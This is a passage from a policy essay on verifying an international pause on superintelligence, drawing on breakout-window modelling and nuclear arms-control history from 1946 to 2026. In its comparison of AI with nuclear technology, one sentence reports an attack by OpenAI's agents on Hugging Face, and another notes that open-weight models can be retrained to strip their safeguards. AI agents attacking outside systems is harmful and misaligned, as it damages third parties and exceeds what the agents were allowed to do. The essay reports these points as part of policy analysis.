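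The length of the window also depends on what counts as decisive. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. But in the model, a leader that waited out the whole three years would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only that achievement counted.

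In this model, a cheater who is caught loses only what it had hoped to gain and returns to an ordinary race. The draft treaty would allow sanctions, sabotage and even military strikes. If these left a caught cheater with minus one point instead of one, a 17 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the critical window would fall to about 3.3 months. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspection, provided that everyone believes they would be imposed and that imposing them does not start a war.

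A shared fear of catastrophe makes both governments want an agreement, but it can also weaken the threat of restarting the race, which enforces it. The baseline uses milder risks than the forecasters' scenario behind the model. If governments believed the forecasters' figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a restart less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

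The most questionable assumption is that a secret project has as much compute as the follower's normal programme, and that this compute keeps growing. Under inspection, the project would have only hidden chips. With 1.5 per cent of the normal research compute, its own research would run at about 12 per cent of normal speed, because research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of compute. By the formula above, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12.

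The 26-month figure would fall to about five months after five years if the hidden stock also doubled every six months, but it would not change if every new chip went to a monitored site. Tracking new chips, the easiest part of verification, could therefore do the most to preserve the time available to respond. It would not prevent a state from openly seizing its declared chips, but the other side would know at once.

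### A five-year pause

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, longer than any agreement in the table, and starts at a later stage of AI development than Gan's. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI. Plan A's begins at the point where Gan's model ends, which is two months before superintelligence on the plan's default course.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would need just over a decade, roughly as expected if research slowed in proportion to compute (two months divided by 0.015 is 11 years). Under Gan's square-root rule, it would need only about 16 months. Five years lies between the two, so the safety of the pause may depend on how compute affects the speed of research done by AI systems, which nobody has measured well. If the square-root rule is closer to the truth, inspectors would have to find a hidden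 project in its first year or so, or keep hidden chips far below 1.5 per cent.

Governments could gain more time to catch a breach by dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. The draft agreement does not require this, because people would lose the AI they already use. Plan A is riskier in this respect because both countries keep building data centres.

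### Will better algorithms defeat chip controls?

All these methods assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of specialised hardware. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by about two-thirds each year, work that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 100 in a little over four years and a single chip in about eight and a half. Inspectors would soon be looking for hardware that fits in a container, and later for individual computers. The people who drafted the treaty accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and think it would be wrong to monitor them even if it were possible.

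Their answer is the restriction on research. How much time this would gain depends on how progress responds to effort. If effort fell to 10 per cent of its earlier level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10,000 chips to 100 would take about 42 years instead of four. If progress slowed only with the square root of effort, it would take about 13. Limits on compute should also slow research, because several of the most important advances show their full benefit only in large training runs.

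The average rate of progress may be a poor guide, though. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another leap like that could make hidden sites dangerous before inspectors had any warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need little computing power from the start. A secret project could also start with open-weight models that people have already downloaded and use them to do research.

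Supporters of a long halt can reply that chip controls need to last only until researchers know how to align superintelligence. Controls that work for ten years would be enough if alignment takes eight, but not if it takes 30. Verification might also improve in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, perhaps by finding patterns in satellite images and sales records that human analysts would miss. But both sides would have to trust the monitoring AI, and a state breaking the agreement could use AI to hide the breach.

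## The attempt to control nuclear weapons early, 1945 to 1949

Governments trying to control nuclear weapons in the late 1940s also had to ask whether they could detect a secret breach in time. At first, only the United States had the bomb. It tested the first one in July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and within a year had offered to hand the technology over to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949. People who want a treaty on superintelligence cite the American offer, while those who think a treaty is hopeless cite the Soviet rejection.

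In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. They think the radical idea of international control got a hearing because a catastrophic war had just ended and people had seen what one bomb could do to a city. The founding of the United Nations also made new international bodies seem natural, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for control. In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study how such control could be achieved.

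### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The US State Department asked five consultants for a plan, and they delivered it in March 1946 after about seven weeks. It is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The leading scientist among them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

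The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why they unanimously gave up on it as the main safeguard. Making nuclear fuel and making bomb material are largely the same process, so inspectors would have to work out what each plant's owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check employees as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want the job, and those who took it would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. Suspicion would also encourage cheating, because a government that doubted its rivals would have reason to start its own secret project.

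Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits. It would also run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do less dangerous work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Any state that opened its own uranium mine would be in breach, whatever it meant to do with the uranium. They called this an unambiguous "danger signal", and other states could act on it without waiting for evidence of a bomb. The rule was practical because every route to a bomb needed uranium, which had few commercial uses in 1946.

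The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. The plan therefore spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs to avoid falling behind. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada serve a similar purpose, but if Plan A breaks down, the owners destroy the chips. A breakdown of the 1946 plan would have left several countries with the means to make bombs.

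States would have accepted these arrangements voluntarily, and the consultants proposed no punishment for a state that broke the rules. They also protected the American position during the transition by having the Authority take over raw materials first and research on explosives last, and by not fixing when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the secrets needed for the negotiations might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

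Much of the nuclear power that the plan left to countries and companies depended on "denaturing" nuclear fuel by adding a different form of the same element. The consultants thought this would let private reactors use the fuel while making it hard to turn into a bomb, though they admitted that a large effort could reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it has not worked out since.

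### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, kept the international authority but called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Violations would include seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the plan, none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to protect an offender.

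Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for a long debate. In the terms of the last section, the response window was too short for a procedure that one government could block.

Member states would have agreed to the punishments in advance, but the other members could then have used force against a great power despite its objections. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret the plan as allowing even atomic attack, which at first only the United States could have carried out. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence also permits force, but its council decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could be outvoted.

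Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the clause hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote, and a vote would not make them willing to. They seem right about the great powers, but the clause would have made more difference to smaller countries, which a great power could otherwise have shielded with its veto. Baruch, however, had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly give way on it.

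Baruch also made the plan more favourable to American business and security. It would leave more of the mining to private companies. A survey of uranium and thorium would come first, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the whole system of control and punishment was working.

### Gromyko's reply and the dispute over sequence

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted countries to ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). In July Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone. *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past) reports him as saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the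 importance of inspection. Since the veto would still apply, the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does dangerous nuclear work | The international authority | The international authority, with more room for private mining | Individual countries, which may not make weapons |
| What happens first | The authority takes control of raw materials | The authority surveys raw materials | Countries ban and destroy weapons |
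| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with no date set | Once control and penalties are in force | Within three months |
| Who punishes a violator | Left open | The other members, without a veto | National courts, or the Security Council with a veto |

Each sequence was dangerous for one side if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have had its bombs and learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium. Wallace pointed out that Baruch was asking Moscow to start by giving up the only thing it had to bargain with, its secrecy about uranium and scientific progress. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether a Soviet project was continuing. They would have kept the knowledge and the factories to make more, but they relied on the existing bombs to offset the much larger Soviet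 army in Europe.

At the end of December 1946, the UN commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively blocked the plan because it could not work unless it covered Soviet territory. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although discussions continued into 1948.

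### Why the negotiations failed

Historians' first explanation is Stalin's determination to have the bomb. Those cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he was fully committed to it after August 1945 and would probably have refused any form of international control. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, because he expected to catch up or compensate with a larger army. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb. Hindsight may have influenced his view, but papers from Stalin's files support it. A collection of these papers, Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

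American leaders were also unwilling to give up their monopoly first, partly because they expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman believed him in early 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientists, had warned in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. The monopoly lasted about four years. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a large concession, and by mid-1946 both the US administration and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

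Distrust of inspection would have been an obstacle even if the governments had been more willing to cooperate. Washington knew so little about the Soviet project that it would have needed very thorough inspection, but Stalin opposed any foreign mission on Soviet soil. Inspectors might have weakened his hold on the country, and their findings could have been used as a list of targets. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both sides.

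In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned many Americans against sharing anything, though historians disagree about how much it changed government policy. Espionage also reduced what the United States had to offer, because Soviet scientists were already receiving technical material from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and others. The United States had published a good deal itself, including an official history of the project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had supported publishing the history to justify the project's cost and to mark out what could be made public, and he wrongly believed it would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

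Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of these causes would each have been enough to prevent a treaty. Stalin would probably have gone on building his bombs even if the Americans had offered to destroy theirs first. If he had wanted an agreement, the Americans would still have insisted on inspections that he could not accept. Better diplomacy would therefore probably not have produced a treaty. They admit that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

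The quality of decisions may still have mattered. Groves controlled most of the secret information, so few officials could challenge his forecast. In January 1946 American planners drew up a war plan that assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe advise governments to consult a wide range of people about powerful technologies and to involve technical experts in the main decisions. They also found that support for control depended partly on officials with mixed motives, such as wanting to please voters or keep a rival department out. Such officials can get a proposal adopted, but those in 1946 dropped theirs when it became inconvenient.

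### Calls to threaten or attack the Soviet Union

Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. American generals such as Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum that American bombers would destroy Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. This would have used coercion to impose a plan that its designers had meant to rest on consent.

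The philosopher Bertrand Russell held a similar view for a time, but accounts differ on how far he went. One member of an audience remembered him arguing that the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because a later war would be far worse. David Blitz, a Russell scholar whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, says Russell called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. Russell denied in 1953 that he had ever supported a preventive war, but said in a 1959 BBC interview that he had, and that he did not regret it. He explained that he had wanted great pressure put on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, expected it to give way, and thought war might be necessary if it did not.

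These accounts are easier to reconcile if Russell wanted the United States to threaten war but hoped it would never have to fight. That was still a dangerous policy, since he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to act on it. The policy also depended on Stalin believing that the United States could win quickly.

The evidence about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, is weaker. His best-known remark, that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow he would ask why not today, comes from a 1957 obituary in Life magazine, which dated it to 1950. If the quotation and the date are right, he said it after the first Soviet test had ended the American nuclear monopoly. He may well have held the same view earlier, but a secondhand remark published after his death is poor evidence of what he would have advised in 1946.

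### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

The United States had only about seven atomic bombs in early 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Secrecy hid the shortage so well that Truman was shocked to learn of it in 1947. If half of the 13 bombs had reached and destroyed their targets, the Soviet Union would have lost six or seven sites in an enormous country. American planners also found it very hard to choose targets because they did not know where the important ones were.

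A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would probably have started a general war. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and its planners expected the Soviet army to occupy Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that millions of Soviets would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies. In Patell and Guest's model, a preventive attack was unlikely to succeed and would have done great harm. If an attack had a 20 per cent chance of working and a war was half as bad as losing independence, attacking would have been the worse choice even for a government certain that a Soviet bomb meant defeat.

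Emery‑Xu and colleagues credit the United States with restraint and see no reason to expect the same from whoever builds transformative AI. Restraint did play some part, since the public was tired of war and some officials thought a surprise attack would violate American principles. But the shortage of bombs and the size of the Soviet army probably explain more, so the episode is weak evidence about what a government would do if it could win easily.

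Officials who expected the American monopoly to last many more years saw no need to fight a war to preserve it, and thought alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union in the meantime. Their overconfidence also made a treaty seem less urgent. Public support for a preventive war grew only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

The monopoly was not much help in diplomacy either. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first hoped the bomb would strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviet Union. He found that it did not, which was part of the reason he turned to international control in late 1945.

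The United States also tried to control the raw material. Groves secretly tried to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that an American and British trust controlled 97 per cent of output. He thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not exploit it quickly, but he underestimated its ability to find better supplies. Chip export controls use the same method, with the advantage that advanced chips must be manufactured, while uranium can be mined. But a supplier can still misjudge how much a determined rival will spend on a substitute. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a rough calculation that annual Soviet output was 14 times the cost of the American bomb project. A Soviet project of the same cost, spread over four years, would have taken less than 2 per cent of output a year, although the Soviet economy had looked too weak to support one.

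### Does it help to act before an arms race?

Control is simpler in practical terms when it starts early. In 1946 an agreement would have had to cover a handful of bombs and a few large plants in one country. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 weapons, and Britain had joined the nuclear powers.

Acting early was politically harder because the two sides had such different things to give up. The United States expected to stay ahead, and the Soviet Union did not want to lock in its own inferiority. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military strength among the few changes that might have made a deal possible. As a rival catches up, governments may find it easier to reach a deal but harder to control the technology.

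The United States and China are much closer in AI capability than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. Both have data centres to declare and training runs to stop, so they could take matching steps at the same time and avoid some of the dispute over who goes first. But if Parrack is right that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, an equal cap would restrict the United States more, while inspections might reveal more about China's smaller and more secretive programme.

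Slow negotiation may be a greater problem today. Baruch gave his speech ten months after Hiroshima, and the vote came almost 17 months after the bombing. An American lead in AI of seven to nine months would have disappeared before the speech. Governments that want to use such a lead to negotiate would need a draft agreement and tested means of inspection before anyone was close to superintelligence.

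The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had advised Roosevelt to begin earlier, by telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone had used it. Roosevelt came away suspecting Bohr might be a security risk. Nobody can know whether Bohr's approach would have worked, but Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so telling the Soviet Union would have revealed less than Roosevelt thought.

A smaller agreement might also have been easier to reach. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a partial measure of this kind, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later built on it. But these measures came after the arms race had begun and did not stop it. Measures that do not stop a race may be acceptable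 for a weapon that governments can keep without using, but they are less reassuring if one laboratory outside the agreement could lose control of a superintelligence.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is in some ways harder to control than nuclear technology was. States ran all the early nuclear projects, whereas private companies develop most AI and publish much of the science. Outlawing private uranium mines would have disrupted little in 1946, but billions of people and most large businesses now have some use for AI chips. A rule against possessing them would therefore need many exemptions. The hope that some AI systems can be made permanently safe for general use resembles the hope for denatured fuel, since users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

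The danger from AI is also less visible. Everyone knew about Hiroshima, but AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did little damage, and people can reasonably disagree about what it shows.

The limits on the American nuclear monopoly may not apply to a monopoly on superintelligence. After 1945, the United States lacked the material to make more bombs quickly. A state with a superintelligence could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and might use them to find the kinds of targets that American planners could not. But it would also face several countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, a threat the United States did not face at the time.

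*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. An agreement in 1946 would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreigners to its mines and factories, and the United States to give up the weapon it relied on to defend Europe. These concessions would have been substantial, although the paper considers the loss of sovereignty in arms control largely symbolic. An AI agreement that limited data centres would also require real sacrifices, and governments will want to know what they get in return.

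An agreement on superintelligence might protect governments from their own projects. That protection mattered much less in 1946, because an American bomb in storage threatened the Soviet Union but posed little danger to the United States by itself. The shared danger from misaligned AI would make an agreement easier to reach, but only among leaders who believed the danger was real. In 1946 both governments knew what an atomic bomb could do, but neither feared an arms race enough to accept the other's terms.

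## Later arms treaties, civilian agreements and disarmament by force

After the 1946 talks failed, governments limited several dangerous technologies, mostly by treaty but sometimes by sabotage and bombing. The first six cases in the table rely on the consent of their members, though several also involve pressure on outsiders, and the last three rely on force.

| Case | When states acted | What each gave up | How others checked | Who enforced it | What happened |
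|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968, when five states had tested nuclear weapons | Most members gave up the bomb; the five promised to negotiate disarmament | Inspectors visit members without bombs | Mainly the superpowers | Nine states have the bomb today |
| US-Soviet (later US-Russian) arms limits | 1972 to 2010, when both had thousands of warheads | Both accepted similar limits | Satellites, and later inspectors too | Each side, by being able to build more | Large cuts, but the last limits expired in February 2026 |
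| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972, after the United States had renounced these weapons | All members gave up the weapons | No inspections | The UN Security Council, where great powers have a veto | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993, 78 years after their first large-scale use | All members gave up the weapons and their stocks | Inspectors visit stockpiles and chemical plants | Members, through a joint organisation | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but a few states still used such weapons |
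| Montreal Protocol | 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole | Rich countries gave up the chemicals first, poorer ones later | National reports and measurements of the air | Members, by restricting trade with outsiders | Members phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals |
| CERN | 1954, at the start of large-scale particle physics | Members gave money, but kept their own laboratories | Members share staff and publish results | Members, through a joint council | Still running |
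| Strike on Osirak | 1981, before the reactor started | Iraq agreed to nothing | Israeli intelligence | Israel | The reactor never ran, but Iraq began a secret bomb programme |
| Stuxnet | Until 2010, while Iran was enriching uranium | Iran agreed to nothing | Intelligence and inspectors' reports | Probably the United States and Israel | Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges and replaced them |
| Attacks on Iran | June 2025 and from February 2026 | Iran agreed to nothing beforehand | Iran keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites | Israel and the United States | Enrichment plants destroyed or damaged, but the uranium survived |

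### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the other members are not building bombs, but nobody has similar powers to check the five.

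President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Only nine have it today. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, since many countries that could have built a bomb had little use for one, but pressure from the superpowers also helped. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that the superpowers gave security guarantees to states that complied and threatened states that did not. South Korea and Taiwan both ended secret weapons work under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. They did consent to the treaty, but refusing could have lost them that protection.

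Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Iraq joined but broke the treaty by running a large secret programme. Inspectors who visited Iraq's declared sites missed it, and they learned its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can decide whether to accept it.

Non-proliferation also takes constant work to maintain. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that suppliers want to sell to the countries they are supposed to exclude, and that this pressure grows as the danger seems to fade. After the Cold War, for instance, a looser arrangement replaced the strict Western controls on exports to communist countries. The NPT is under strain too. In December 2026 the journal of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, published a letter on why the last three conferences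 to review the treaty had failed.

### American and Russian limits after New START

The superpowers began to limit their own nuclear forces in 1972, when each could already retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed that year, restricted missile defences. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched the destruction. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

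The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Treaties account for some of the decline, but the deepest cuts came when the Cold War was ending and neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted to pay for so many weapons. Arms control may have worked best when the rivalry between the two countries was already fading.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Kroenig and Marine write in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026) that the world now has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the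 first time since the 1970s.

China has little reason to accept a cap now. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. An equal limit near China's level would require the other two to give up most of their weapons, while a limit near theirs would let China build thousands more. Kroenig and Marine cite a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035.

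The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether the United States will cut 2,000 of its own. But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. American and Chinese officials had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

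Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests a pledge that would be easier to make, in which each of the three would stay at or below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All are already below 700, so none would have to cut anything, and satellites could be used to count the missiles and bombers. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could still catch up, and deciding whether to count China's empty missile silos would be awkward. Lewis wants the pledge mainly to gain time for talks.

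A similar pledge on AI could set a ceiling above what any country has yet built. Governments would sign this more readily than a halt, but their companies could keep racing until they reached the ceiling. Compliance would also be harder to check than with a limit on missiles.

### How states leave treaties

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the ABM Treaty required six. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement. That is fairly short for an international agreement, at about the 28th percentile in a sample of 86.

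The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. In 2019 it left the 1987 missile treaty, saying Russia had deployed a forbidden missile. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but the legal dispute did not prevent the test.

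The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty once the weapon it restricted had begun to look more useful. Members of an agreement on superintelligence might also be tempted to withdraw at the worst time, when research had just made superintelligence look achievable. A notice period does at least make a breakout open rather than secret. Six months' warning would be close to the critical response window of 6.89 months in Gan's model, though a state that had prepared in secret would need less time.

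### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections because its founders did not think inspections could work. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that governments signed anyway because a violation would not have threatened their survival. Biological weapons could infect the attacker's own side, and British analysts thought they added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs.

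The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. It had run for well over a decade before such a senior insider came forward, which is a reason for some caution about Scher's hope that whistleblowers would expose banned AI research.

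The case also weakens the idea that a good substitute is enough to make a treaty work. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still broke the convention. Because it had this substitute, it gave up little by signing. Inspections might have made it harder to cheat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes inspections, and the great powers accepted them on their own territory. Inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and they still visit commercial chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has. The convention also puts pressure on states that haven't joined by restricting sales of certain chemicals to them.

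Inspections work best on stocks that a state has declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept a hidden capability, and its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The threat therefore led Syria to join and give up most of its weapons, but not to declare all of them. Russia had said it had destroyed all its stocks, but British investigators blame it for a nerve agent attack in England in 2018.

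### The Montreal Protocol, CERN and Intelsat

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the CFCs that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, then to end it. Poorer countries got an extra ten years and, from the early 1990s, money to help them make the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. This put pressure on those countries, but they could end it by joining, and eventually every country did.

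Substitutes made phasing out CFCs much easier, though not all of them existed when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Spray cans could already use other gases, but refrigerators and electronics factories needed new chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had said in 1986 that it could develop replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which the treaty then did. A limit on AI might similarly encourage substitutes, such as narrow systems for medicine, but governments that want superintelligence for military power would probably not accept them.

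Cheating on the protocol was also less dangerous. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The delay did some harm, but other countries had a long time to respond because producing foam with a banned CFC for a few years does not give a country power over others.

Twelve European states founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. The members kept their national laboratories, and Britain kept its nuclear weapons. CERN therefore shows that countries will share the cost of an expensive machine, but not that they will give up a military programme to do so.

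Intelsat came closer to an international monopoly, because members had to consult it before setting up a rival international satellite system. But it could not forbid such a system, and European countries founded their own in 1977. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Neither CERN nor Intelsat had to stop anyone from competing, which would be the hardest task of an international monopoly on advanced AI.

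### Osirak and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor was not well suited to this, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been monitoring it.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack had mixed effects. Before it, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons capability without a firm programme to build a bomb. The attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one, and he started a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. Because the attack had closed off the easier route of making plutonium in a reactor, the new programme had to enrich uranium, which was technically harder.

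Defenders of the strike can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But it was the subsequent war and inspections that ended the programme. The strike gained time, but Israel did not know when it attacked that anyone would use that time to disarm Iraq.

Most accounts attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. About 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges broke. Estimates of the delay to Iran's enrichment program range from almost none to about two years. Ivanka Barzashka, who studied the IAEA's data on the plant, argued in 2013 that the worm might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran could then correct.

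Secret sabotage avoided a war, which is the main reason to prefer it to bombing. But it had little lasting effect on Iran's production of enriched uranium. Iran kept installing centrifuges and built up its own ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Iran in December 2026

Both an agreement and force have been used to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and admitted more inspectors. American officials estimated that this would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the deal effective and notes that Trump withdrew from it in 2018 although Iran was complying. Iran later expanded its programme and enriched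 some uranium to 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

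The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations. The war killed thousands of people and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. A memorandum halted the war in June. The Arms Control Association judged that the 2025 strikes set the programme back and stopped enrichment to near weapons grade, but that key materials and technology survived and that the 2026 attacks changed little.

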